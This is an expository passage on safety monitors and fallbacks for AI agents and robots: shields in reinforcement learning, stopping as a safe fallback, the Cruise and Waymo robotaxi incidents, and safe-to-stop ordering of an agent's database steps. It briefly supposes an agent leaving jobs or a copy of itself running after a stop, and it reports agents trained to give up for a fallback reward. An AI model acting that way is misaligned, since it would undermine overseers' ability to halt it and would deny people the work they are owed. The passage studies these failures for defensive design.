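At 50 metres the car is still in a recoverable state, but if it held its speed until the next check, it would be too close to stop. The monitor therefore brakes now, and the car stops 10 metres short of the wall. Slower monitors have to switch to braking earlier, while one that ran ten times a second could let the car hold its speed until it was 42 metres away.

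Now suppose that the danger is the same but the fallback is to do nothing, and that the car coasts without friction. It hits the wall after 2.5 seconds from 50 metres and after 25 seconds from 500 metres. No state in which the car is moving towards the wall is recoverable, whatever the distance, so the monitor could keep the car safe only by never letting it set off towards the wall.

### Accepting a small chance of harm

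A shield that allows no risk at all can block nearly everything in a world where chance plays a part. Many newer shields therefore allow an action if its risk is below a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, compute the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* as

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · m(*s′*)

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*, P is the chance of reaching each, and m(*s′*) is the smallest chance of eventual harm that any policy could achieve from there. If no action is below the threshold, a shield that offers the agent a list of actions offers the least risky ones. In a shield that replaces actions, the user chooses the replacement, which can be as simple as braking or doing nothing where that is safe.

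Their software comes with MiniGridSafe, a set of small gridworlds with hazards. In the slippery-cliff world, the agent has to reach a goal without sliding into lava. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling in. On a slippery tile, it has a 0.1 chance of sliding in the direction of the tile's tilt whatever action it takes, so standing still beside the lava is not safe. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shield makes the agent keep a minimum distance from the lava. On average over five training runs, both shielded agents earned high rewards early and fell in only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

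The second test adds an opponent that walks a fixed patrol route. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for being caught and 0.01 for each step, to discourage waiting. The shield allows no risk of being caught, and computes that risk as if the opponent were doing its best to catch the agent. With the shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept clear of the opponent. Without it, the agent never learned to avoid the opponent well, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily. Pranger and Könighofer attribute the difference to the shielded agent being able to learn the task without also having to learn by trial and error how to avoid the opponent. Both test worlds are tiny, and the software can handle only small problems because it has to list every state explicitly.

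Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. An agent that takes an independent 1 per cent risk a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of coming to harm. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that whether an action is acceptable can depend on the agent's earlier actions, which may have used up some of the permitted risk. A shield that uses only the current state cannot account for this.

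They also prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and leave every safe policy alone. Their proof amounts to the following case. A coin toss puts the agent in one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, and the limit on the chance of death is one half. An agent that takes the fatal door only in the left room meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the right room. A shield that never interfered with either agent would have to allow the fatal door in both rooms. It would then also allow an agent that always takes the fatal door and is certain to die.

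A shield has information only about the room the agent is in, but staying within the limit also depends on what the agent would have done in the other room, so the shield's design must include an assumption about that. Heck and colleagues found that shields designed for the worst case allowed the same actions in practice as shields that tolerate no risk, while shields designed for the best case blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and gave a weaker guarantee. Their preferred method gradually adds permitted actions, for example from a log of past behaviour, as long as the total stays within the limit. It is safe and much more permissive, but it may need a very large set of recorded histories.

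### Dividing the risk between steps

A simpler way to limit the total is to give each step a share of it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) does this for machines whose equations of motion are unknown. The method starts from a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the machine never leaves while the backup is in control. The invariant set must lie within the safe states. The machine may leave the invariant set as long as the backup can bring it back.

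Before each action, the monitor predicts what would happen if the machine took the proposed action and then followed the backup for a fixed number of steps. The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that learns from recorded movements and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The monitor uses them to compute a region for each future step that should contain the machine with high probability. It allows the action if every region lies within the safe states and the last one lies within the invariant set. Otherwise the backup acts.

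Let *ε*ₜ be the chance, at step *t*, that the backup would fail to bring the machine back safely. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the machine starts in the invariant set, the total chance of harm is at most the sum of these per-step risks. The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. For example, 200 steps with a risk of 0.0001 each give a total of at most 0.02, so the machine has at least a 98 per cent chance of staying safe. If the machine runs indefinitely, the per-step risks have to shrink so that their sum stays finite. One suitable sequence is 6*ε*/(*π*²(*t* + 1)²), where *ε* is the total allowed risk. It gives about 61 per cent of the total to the first step and only 0.006 per cent to the hundredth, so the shield becomes very strict later on.

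Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. At the end of training, the shielded agent had the maximum return of 200 and a safety probability of 1.000. PPO-Lag, a common method that penalises violations during training but does not block them, had a return of 188 and a safety probability of 0.910. CPO, another method without a shield, also scored 200 and 1.000, so the result is weaker evidence for shielding than it seems. The methods differed more on a variant that rewards the cart for moving at a set speed. The shielded agent stayed perfectly safe but had a return of only 30.7, while PPO-Lag had a return of 171 with a safety probability of 0.811, and CPO had 152 with 0.980.

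Those figures describe the end of training. Early on, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate its uncertainty reliably, the shielded agents violated the safety limits. The guarantee applies only once the model is well calibrated, and it assumes that the prediction errors roughly follow a bell curve.

The hardest test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed safe and collected the full survival bonus of 1,000, but the learned policy never acted. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the simple backup controller and its small invariant set. When a backup can recover only from states close to perfect balance, the task policy can safely visit very few states.

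### Learning the fallback as well

Designers do not always have a good backup controller. *RECREG*, also by Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), trains one alongside the task policy. The task policy learns to earn rewards, while the backup learns only to minimise the chance of ever breaking the safety rules. The shield allows an action if taking it and then following the backup keeps the risk below the current step's share of the allowed risk. As the backup improves, its recoverable set grows and the task policy gets more freedom.

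An earlier method, Recovery RL, also trained two policies, but it judged actions by the risk of the combined system, in which the task policy is in charge most of the time. An action can then look dangerous because the task policy would handle the aftermath badly, even if the backup policy could handle it well. Goodall and Belardinelli also change how the task policy learns from a blocked action. They assign the blocked action a value of zero, because an agent credited with the replacement action's reward could get stuck proposing the same unsafe action.

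RECREG has three modes. If the designers know the exact probability of every outcome, they can compute the risks in advance, and the guarantee holds from the start of training. If they don't, the agent can either estimate the probabilities from experience or learn the risk of each action directly. Estimating the probabilities takes a lot of experience, because the number of times the agent must have tried each action in each state grows with (*H*/*ε′*)², where *H* is the number of steps within which danger becomes apparent and *ε′* is the error the designers tolerate. Halving the tolerated error therefore quadruples the data needed. The method also assumes that such an *H* exists. Goodall and Belardinelli think this is realistic for many hazards, since a car that has passed its last chance to brake will soon crash, and a submarine that does not surface will run out of oxygen.

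Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG's exact mode with ProbShield, which also needs exact knowledge but divides the permitted risk among the possible next states in a more complicated way. RECREG earned the higher return on each of four small tasks. In a Pac-Man-like maze with a required safety probability of 0.99, RECREG achieved 0.997 and ProbShield 0.993. RECREG's worst safety result was 0.951 on a media-streaming task that required 0.96, while ProbShield achieved 0.990. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the shortfall to measurement error, which is plausible, since the reported margin was 0.009.

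A version of RECREG with neural networks played Seaquest from the screen image. One safety rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG outscored the other safe-learning methods with a low rate of violations. A second rule forbade running out of oxygen or being hit. It was less informative because breaking it also hurts the score, and even an agent with no safety training seldom broke it.

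*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model of the environment. It gives the agent a budget of expected harm and mixes the agent's choices with those of a learned backup policy just enough to stay within that budget. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the agent has learned to estimate the harm that would follow if the backup took over.

### When the model is wrong

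All these designs need a way to predict the hazard, a fallback that can cope with it, and a switch that comes while the fallback can still succeed. If the prediction is wrong, the other two can fail as well. Suppose the car from the earlier example is on a wet road, where it can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared and needs 80 metres to stop. A monitor still set for a dry road lets the car hold its speed when it is 70 metres from the wall and switches to the fallback only at 50 metres. The fallback brakes as hard as the wet road allows, but the car still hits the wall at about 12 metres per second.

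If the monitor knew only that the brakes could manage between 2.5 and 5, it could plan for the worst and let the car hold its speed only at 100 metres or more. On a dry road, the car would then start braking 40 metres earlier than necessary. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same reasoning to shields that learn from data. They estimate a range for the probability of each outcome instead of a single number, and build the shield as if an opponent picked the worst values in every range. The shield's safety guarantee holds if the true values lie within those ranges.

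The intervals are wide when data are scarce. If an agent has tried an action 10 times and never slipped, the method's 95 per cent interval for the chance of slipping extends up to 31 per cent. After 100 tries without a slip, the upper limit is 3.6 per cent, and after 20,000 it is about 0.02 per cent. In practice the intervals have to be wider, because the 95 per cent confidence must hold for every outcome of every action at once. An event that has never happened in the data might still be possible. To rule it out, the designers have to know in advance which outcomes can occur, or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability.

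Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested these shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and a Pac-Man-like game, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields that used single estimates often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently failed to reach the required level of safety. The robust shields reached it but earned lower rewards when data were scarce. In the slippery version of the Pac-Man-like game, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could be built. With more data, the robust shields' results came close to those of a shield with perfect knowledge.

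These tests used only 15 episodes per configuration, with three training runs, too few to reveal a small shortfall in safety, so the proof is the better reason to trust the robust shields. The proof still requires data from the environment where the agent will work, or from an accurate simulator. If the road gets wet after the data are collected, the true braking power may lie outside the learned range.

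### From cars to conversations

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) want to extend this kind of filter to AI systems that talk to people. In their main example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, and the child picks a metal one and later puts it in the microwave. The advice does no immediate harm, just as a car speeding towards stopped traffic has not yet hit anything. A filter that looked ahead would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

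The filter has the same parts as in robotics, but the state is the chatbot's internal representation of the conversation instead of a position and a speed. The person has the role that the environment has in Alshiekh and colleagues' game. The designers decide which human behaviours are plausible enough to consider, and the filter guards against the worst of them. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest training the fallback against a simulated user that tries to bring about harm.

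They prove that if the monitor judges the starting point safe, the conversation never enters a failure state, whatever replies the chatbot's task policy proposes and whatever the user does within the assumed range. The theorem holds for any fallback, as long as the monitor can accurately predict whether it will work. As with Hopper, a weak fallback would make the filter intervene often and confine the conversation to a few topics and replies.

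The proof is harder to rely on here than in robotics. A state counts as a failure only if the AI's own representation indicates that something may have gone wrong. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot may not notice the distress a remark causes, and the guarantee would not cover harm the AI cannot detect. People are also much harder to predict than brakes. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which still allow rare but disastrous failures.

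They define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times, so harm from any source counts. They also want the AI to be useful, and point out that if avoiding failures the AI itself causes were enough, "we could simply not turn it on". Their chatbot therefore needs a fallback that can respond appropriately, just as the car needs one that can brake.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) tests a version of this proposal in simulated driving. The filter works from text and learns to recognise dangerous proposed actions and choose actions that get the car out of danger. The researchers compare it with language models that are only instructed to act as safety filters, and with a filter that sees the simulator's true state and controls the car directly. They also check whether the monitor is too cautious by testing whether the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe after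 an action the monitor rejected.

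## When doing nothing is a safe fallback

A chatbot harms nobody if it is never turned on. Bajcsy and Fisac do not consider this sufficient, but it suggests a simple fallback. If the danger comes only from what an AI does, stopping it should end the danger, and nobody has to build a controller that can brake or steer. This reasoning is valid, but it depends on five premises, some of which fail in ordinary situations.

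### Five premises

Suppose an AI agent is moving a clinic's 40,000 patient records from an old database to a new one, and a monitor can stop it at any moment. Stopping is a safe fallback if all of these are true:

1. The harm that the designers have to prevent would come from the AI's own actions. In this case, the agent might lose or scramble records.
2. The AI is not holding back an outside danger. The old server works, so the records are safe where they are.
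3. Nothing harmful that the AI started is still under way, such as a half-finished deletion.
4. The stop takes effect. The agent has not left a scheduled job or a second copy of itself running.
5. Nobody depends on the AI's work continuing. The receptionists can go on using the old database.

Once the stop has taken effect, the AI takes no further actions. Any later harm must come from its earlier actions, from an outside event, or from the absence of the work it was doing. A burst pipe could still flood the clinic, but the AI would not have caused that harm, so the fallback does not have to prevent it.

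An AI can both hold back a danger and provide a service, as one that dispatches ambulances does. The two roles are worth checking separately because engineers have to look for them in different places. They can find outside dangers by inspecting the equipment, for example for a failing server, but to find dependence they have to look at what people have stopped doing for themselves since the AI arrived.

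Engineers can rarely be certain of any of this, but they can put a number on each way in which stopping might go wrong. As with a shield's per-step risks, the sum of these numbers is an upper limit on the total:

Pr[ harm after a stop ] ≤ *p*(danger released) + *p*(harm under way) + *p*(stop fails) + *p*(service missed)

Suppose the engineers estimate these at 0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.0002 for the clinic. The total, 0.0008, is within a limit of 0.001. If the old server were failing and the agent were rescuing its records, the first estimate alone might be 0.3, and the clinic would need a fallback that can finish the rescue.

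### What inaction saves the engineers

When the fallback is inaction, the recoverable set becomes

R(inaction, *ε*) = { states *s* : Pr[ harm | start in *s* and issue no further actions ] ≤ *ε* }

These are the safe-to-stop states, and as with any other fallback, the monitor allows only actions that keep the system among them.

When doing nothing is safe, engineers don't have to design, train or verify a backup controller. This is a large advantage, because a poor backup can make the whole system useless, as it did for the one-legged Hopper robot. Doing nothing takes no skill, yet if the premises hold throughout a task, it is a safe fallback in every state the task passes through.

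When the fallback is to do nothing, the engineers also have less of the world to model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires the model behind a safety guarantee to cover every future effect of the AI and its surroundings that matters to the specification. With a skilled fallback, this includes the effects of every action the fallback might take, so a monitor that relies on braking needs a model of how the brakes behave on a wet road. The clinic's monitor only has to predict what the databases will look like if the proposed command runs and nothing follows it. If the limit covers only AI-caused harm, the model can also leave out whatever would happen with or without the agent, such as how many patients fall ill that month.

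Someone still has to know that the old server is healthy and that nobody is waiting for the new database, and neither fact would show up in a model of the records. Choosing inaction as the fallback therefore moves some of the work from the monitor to the people who decide where to use the agent. They may check these things only once, before the agent starts.

### A specification that inaction always meets

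An AI that never acts always scores zero under Dalrymple's specification for ARIA. At least one policy therefore complies with any limit above zero that the designers choose.

A limit on all harm may be impossible to meet. In the power-grid example, that limit allowed 100 cases of injury. If the best possible controller still left 120, no policy would comply. The engineers might never find this out, because a failed search for a compliant controller could just mean they hadn't searched hard enough. Under a limit on AI-caused harm, they can leave the AI idle while they keep looking.

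However, an idle AI is useless. Dalrymple acknowledges that safety counts for little unless the safe system can replace less safe ones. Training can also push an AI towards always choosing the fallback. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), researchers trained agents on a maze in which they could either try to reach a goal within 50 steps or walk down an always-clear passage to a safe square. When the safe square earned a reward of 0.4, the agents went there every time after a few training updates and stopped solving mazes. The same happened at every reward of 0.3 or more that the researchers tried. At a reward of 0.1, the agent trained with one of the two algorithms almost stopped using the safe square.

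The collapse happens because giving up can earn more than trying. If the goal earns a reward of 1, an agent that reaches it in 20 per cent of attempts earns 0.2 on average by trying and 0.4 by giving up. The researchers could train a sensible policy when the reward for the safe square was lower than the agent's success rate. But an agent succeeds least often early in training, so it may give up before it can improve.

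*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a related problem with agents that are penalized for any difference they make compared with doing nothing. In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually makes a big difference. A heavy penalty then keeps the agent from acting at all, while a light one can allow real damage. Dalrymple's specification avoids part of this problem because it counts only harm, but an agent would still have to predict which of its many small effects will eventually hurt someone.

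### Stopping halfway

Doing nothing guarantees zero AI-caused harm only if the AI has never acted, but a fallback usually takes over from an AI that has. Let *π*ₜ be the policy that lets the AI work until time *t* and then does nothing. If *t* = 0, the AI never acts, and the chance of AI-caused harm is zero. If *t* > 0, harm is measured by comparing a world that the AI has been changing with one that it has never touched, and the chance of harm could be anything.

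Suppose the clinic's agent deletes each record from the old database as soon as it has copied the record to the new one, and the monitor stops the agent after 15,000 records. The receptionists search the old database and find nothing for those patients, and a doctor prescribes one of them a drug they are allergic to, because the allergy is recorded only in the new database. If the agent had never started, or had finished, every record would be in one place.

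The engineers can fix this by reordering the work. The agent first copies all the records and checks the copies. It then switches the receptionists to the new database in a single step, and deletes the originals only after the switch. If the monitor stops the agent at any point, the receptionists still have a complete database.

A monitor can enforce a safe order of actions without knowing the agent's plan if it allows an action only when stopping right afterwards would still be safe. If safety means limiting the harm the AI causes, the agent starts in a state where stopping is safe, because stopping before its first action is the same as never acting. Each allowed action leads to another such state, so the monitor can always stop the agent safely. The monitor would reject the first early deletion, because stopping right after it would leave a patient's record missing from the database in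 use.

This reasoning can fail in two ways. First, when outcomes are uncertain, each action adds a little risk, which accumulates over a long task. Second, the environment can change while the agent works. If the old server starts to fail on the second day, stopping may no longer be safe, even though the agent has done nothing wrong.

### A known safe action in every state

Some of the theory of safe learning makes a similar assumption. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021) study an agent that must learn a task without ever taking an action whose cost exceeds a limit. The agent does not know the costs beforehand and gets only a noisy measurement of each action's cost after taking it. It cannot learn the limits of safety by trial and error, because a single error would break the rule. Amani and colleagues therefore assume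 that in every state the agent knows one safe action and its cost, which is below the limit. They argue that this assumption is necessary because the limit applies from the first round, and they consider it realistic because the safe action could be whatever a company already does.

From there the agent gradually works out which other actions are safe. The method assumes that costs depend linearly on a list of features, so measuring the costs of some actions gives information about the costs of others. The agent adds a margin for uncertainty to each action's estimated cost and only considers actions whose total is within *τ*. If *τ* is 0.5, an action with an estimated cost of 0.3 and a margin of 0.25 is not allowed. Once other measurements have reduced the margin to 0.1, the agent may try it. The agent picks the permitted action with the highest optimistic estimate of future reward.

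Amani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this agent never exceeds the limit. They measure the price in regret, which is the total reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy. Leaving out minor factors, regret grows no faster than

*κ*√(*d*³*H*³*T*)

where *T* is the number of actions taken, *d* the number of features, *H* the length of an episode and *κ* a constant that depends on the safety limit. This nearly matches the best comparable algorithms that ignore safety. Because the bound grows with the square root of *T*, an agent that takes a hundred times as many actions has a tenth of the loss per action.

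If the agent knows which action is safe but not what it costs, it has to repeat that action until it can estimate the cost well enough. In each state and time step, this takes between 16 log(*K*)/*g*² and 64 log(*K*)/*g*² rounds, where *K* is the number of episodes and *g* is the gap between the safe action's cost and the limit. With 10,000 episodes and a gap of 0.4, this is about 920 to 3,700 rounds. Halving the gap quadruples the number of rounds, so an action that is only just safe is a poor choice to start with.

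If the five premises hold in every state, designers can use inaction as the known safe action without any extra work. But it is a strong assumption that every state has a safe action. The car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has none. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) points out that earlier work on the same kind of linear model assumed that only actions, not states, could be unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) needs neither a known safe action nor a known set of safe moves between states. Its method tries to keep the number of violations small but doesn't guarantee that there will be none.

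Robot designers can make doing nothing a safe fallback by restricting where a robot works. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a braking manoeuvre that engineers verify in advance for every state in which the robot is supposed to operate. If the robot has no acceptable action left, it tries this manoeuvre first. If that fails, it reverses along its recent path, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a human to take over. The paper recommends reporting how often the robot uses each fallback, along with its collision rate, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is not useful.

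### Processes that need constant attention

The main published objection to inaction concerns systems that an AI has to keep adjusting. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) agree that doing nothing is a good enough fallback in many settings. But if a monitor catches an agent trying to drive a car into a wall, they argue, blocking the agent is not enough, because something still has to steer the car. They extend the point to an AI that guides a company or a nation. Such an AI might routinely take many small stabilising actions, and blocking it would stop those too.

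Lindner and colleagues make much the same distinction, noting that doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot but not for the driver of a car on a highway. They add that doing nothing can be unsafe even if the AI has not yet acted, because it may have just taken over a moving car from a human. If it then does nothing, the car crashes. The guarantee that an idle AI always meets Dalrymple's specification still holds in this case, but it does not protect the passengers.

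The argument for stopping still holds, because these objections concern systems that are holding back a danger or that people depend on. But they do show that designers cannot use inaction as the fallback for every system. Lindner and colleagues regard designing a safe default for continuous control as an open problem, because writing one from expert knowledge is slow and not always possible. Shah and colleagues note that robotics has methods for calculating which states are recoverable, but it isn't clear how to apply them to the open-ended work of language models. The same difficulty affects checking whether stopping is safe, because a monitor has no equation for determining whether a customer is relying on an unfinished order.

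Doing nothing can also be safe for a machine at one time and unsafe at another. In a moving car, doing nothing is different from stopping, which takes skilled braking. Once the car is standing still with its brakes on, staying there takes no skill.

### A robotaxi that should have stayed still

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

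According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car ran over the pedestrian and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Five hundredths of a second later it started moving again, with her underneath, and reached 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. It stopped after 8.8 seconds because the software detected a wheel slipping, not because it recognised that a person was under the car. Without the wheel slip, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

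The car's fallback was to pull over, which was meant to bring it to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Cruise told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in a filing that its cars pulled over after some collisions and stayed put after others, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. The software mistook this collision for one from the side, so the car pulled the pedestrian forward "rather than remaining stationary", in Cruise's words (Fortune, 2023). Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2023), extra movement after a crash can injure people further or cause another collision.

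When the car first stopped, the case for inaction was strong. Another vehicle might have hit the stopped car, and the pedestrian was already badly hurt, but staying still would not have dragged her along the road. When emergency crews arrived, they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was until they had freed her. Unlike pulling over safely, staying still did not require the car to know where she was. Its software had lost track of her, partly because the car's own body blocked its laser sensors' view.

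Doing nothing would have been wrong a few seconds earlier. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. The car could have avoided hitting her by braking at once, but it sped up slightly. Within about two and a half seconds, the right fallback changed from braking as hard as possible to doing nothing.

### Robotaxis that stayed still too long

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though a car sometimes asks the company for a confirmation check before it goes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. But so many requests for checks came in at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

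According to Fortune (2025), during a power outage Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. Some blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended its service until the following evening. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. That is plausible, since nearly a third of the city had lost power, but it does not excuse Waymo for the cars that blocked traffic.

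Waymo told Fortune (2025) that most trips under way had finished before the cars pulled over or returned to their depots. The main problem was for other road users, who needed the cars to keep moving. Designers who check whether anyone depends on an AI's service therefore have to include bystanders as well as customers. They also have to consider the whole fleet, because other drivers can usually get round one hesitant car, but the blackout made many cars hesitate at the same time.

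Whether the AI caused the obstruction depends on the baseline. It did if we compare the outcome with a world in which the AI never acted, since the car would have stayed in its depot, but not if the comparison starts when the car stopped, since the car was already in the road. As with the clinic's database, the monitor should check whether the car could safely stop after its next move. If the car could end up stranded in the middle of an intersection, it should wait before entering, preferably in a parking space so that it doesn't hold up the lane behind it. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The company then began updating the cars' software to give them more information about regional power cuts.

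A designer who tries to avoid one of these failures can cause the other. Before the October crash, Cruise's cars had already blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews. Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents partly explains why the car moved so quickly to clear the lane. He argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff to assess the scene, even under public pressure to keep traffic moving. This seems right, since blocking a road for a few minutes does far less harm than dragging a person under the car. But it relies on staff responding quickly, and during the blackout Waymo's cars had to wait.

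## Irreversible steps and effects that outlast a stop

Interrupting a software agent can be dangerous even if the agent would do no harm once switched off. Stopping it prevents its next action, but the effects of its earlier actions continue.

Suppose the clinic's agent is also moving the clinic to a new appointment system when the monitor stops it. It has cleared Thursday's old appointments but not yet entered the new ones, so the doctors' lists for that day are empty. It has written to 300 patients asking them to come to a different building, and they will go there. It has scheduled a nightly job that erases old records and started a second agent that phones patients, and both keep running after the stop. A laboratory has stopped posting test results on paper because the agent promised that someone would check for them in the new database.

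Each of these effects needs its own remedy. Someone has to finish or undo the appointments, write to the patients again, cancel the nightly job, shut down the second agent and warn the laboratory. Shutting down the first agent does none of this and may erase the only complete list of what needs to be done.

### Steps after which stopping is still safe

Engineers can avoid much of this by applying the safe-to-stop rule from the clinic's migration, which allows the agent to take a step only if stopping is still safe afterwards. The description of the state must include everything already in motion, such as scheduled jobs, sent messages and other agents. Even if a database is complete, stopping is unsafe when a scheduled job will erase half of it at midnight. Stopping must also be safe during a step, because a power cut can interrupt it.

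Whether a step is reversible doesn't determine whether it satisfies this rule. Taking a hospital's drug records offline for an hour is reversible, but it breaks the rule because nurses would have no records if the agent stopped during that hour. Deleting a spare copy that nobody needs is irreversible, but it satisfies the rule because it is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues similarly note that a rule against every irreversible change would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs.

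They also show why designers should measure how much a step rules out. If the penalty is the same for any irreversible change, an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing by breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *b*:

d(*s*, *b*) = average over all states *x* of max( R(*b*, *x*) − R(*s*, *x*), 0 )

R(*b*, *x*) measures how easily the agent could get from state *b* to state *x*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. Three vases, each whole or broken, give eight states. Breaking one vase puts four of them out of reach, for a score of 4/8, or 0.5, and breaking all three puts seven out of reach, for a score of 7/8, or 0.875. A monitor could use such scores to decide which steps need extra checks. But the scores cannot show that stopping is safe, because the measure gives every lost state the same weight, whether it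 involves a vase or a patient.

### The order of steps in a data migration

Suppose the clinic's server has no room for two copies of the database. The agent reads the records into its working memory, deletes the original, writes the new copy and then redirects the receptionists' software to it. The table compares this order with the safer one, in which the agent copies first and deletes last.

| Order of steps | Stopped after the first step | Stopped after the second step |
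|---|---|---|
| Delete, copy, redirect | The records were only in the agent's memory and are lost | The records exist, but the receptionists see an empty database |
| Copy, redirect, delete | The receptionists use the complete original | The receptionists use the complete copy |

Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent at each of these two points. Out of 1,000 migrations that delete first, about 10 stop at each point, so about 20 fail. If the agent copies first, about 20 migrations are still interrupted, but none leaves the clinic without its records.

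A more cautious monitor causes more failures with the bad order. If it stops the agent 5 per cent of the time at each point, about 98 of the 1,000 migrations fail, and the monitor is responsible for most of the extra failures. Stopping the agent more often under the good order only adds delay.

The good order requires the clinic to pay for enough storage to hold both copies. The redirection has to take effect all at once, or some receptionists will add records to one database while others add them to the other. The agent also has to carry over any records that receptionists add to the original during the copying. If it misses any, the final deletion destroys them, even if nobody interrupts the agent.

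Some tasks have no order of steps that makes it safe to stop at any point. Engineers can then try to make the dangerous steps indivisible. For example, most databases can bundle several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If that is impossible, engineers can write a small program in advance that finishes or undoes the step after an interruption. The fallback then has to act instead of just stopping, but the program is far simpler than the agent, so engineers have a better chance of verifying it.

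### Spacecraft that stay clear when their engines fail

Spacecraft engineers follow the same rule when one craft approaches another. *Rendezvous Mission Risk Reduction Through Passive Safety Analysis* (Goggin and Spencer, 2019) describes approach paths that are passively safe, meaning that no collision will occur if a fault leaves the craft unable to manoeuvre. The engineers are guarding against a breakdown rather than an untrustworthy controller, but in both cases the craft stops issuing commands and drifts.

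*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) writes the rule as a constraint on a craft that inspects another one:

min over the next *T* seconds of ‖*p*(*t*)‖ − (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ≥ 0

*p*(*t*) is the craft's position relative to the other one if its thrusters stay off, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the radii of the two craft. The formula requires the drifting craft to stay at least *r*₁ + *r*₂ away from the other. Only an infinite *T* would guarantee safety for all time. The simulation uses 500 seconds, so a collision after ten minutes of drifting would still satisfy the rule.

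NASA's CAPSTONE 02 mission, which plans to send two small spacecraft to an orbit around the Moon in late 2027, uses a longer period and allows for uncertainty. Down, Plaks and colleagues (2026), in *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations*, describe how the approaching craft will plan its own engine burns. Before each burn, its computer predicts where the craft would drift over the next 48 hours if it lost all control. Navigation errors and slightly inaccurate burns make this prediction uncertain, so the computer calculates an ellipsoid for each moment that should contain the craft with 99 per cent probability. The burn is passively safe if

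distance from the target to the nearest point of the ellipsoid > *r*ₖ, at every moment

where *r*ₖ is the radius of a keep-out sphere around the target. The chance of a collision is much lower than 1 per cent at any given moment, since the craft could be outside the ellipsoid on any side. If the errors follow a bell curve, it is at most about 0.04 per cent. The computer checks a series of separate moments, and if it finds a violation, it tightens the limits and plans the burn again. Errors in the burns largely determine how close the craft can safely come.

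A burn can also end early, leaving the craft on an unplanned path. *Successive Convexification for Passively-Safe Spacecraft Rendezvous on Near Rectilinear Halo Orbit* (2025) describes how to plan approaches that remain passively safe even if the engine delivers less thrust than intended. A half-finished burn is much like a half-finished deletion, and the planner has to allow for it before the burn starts.

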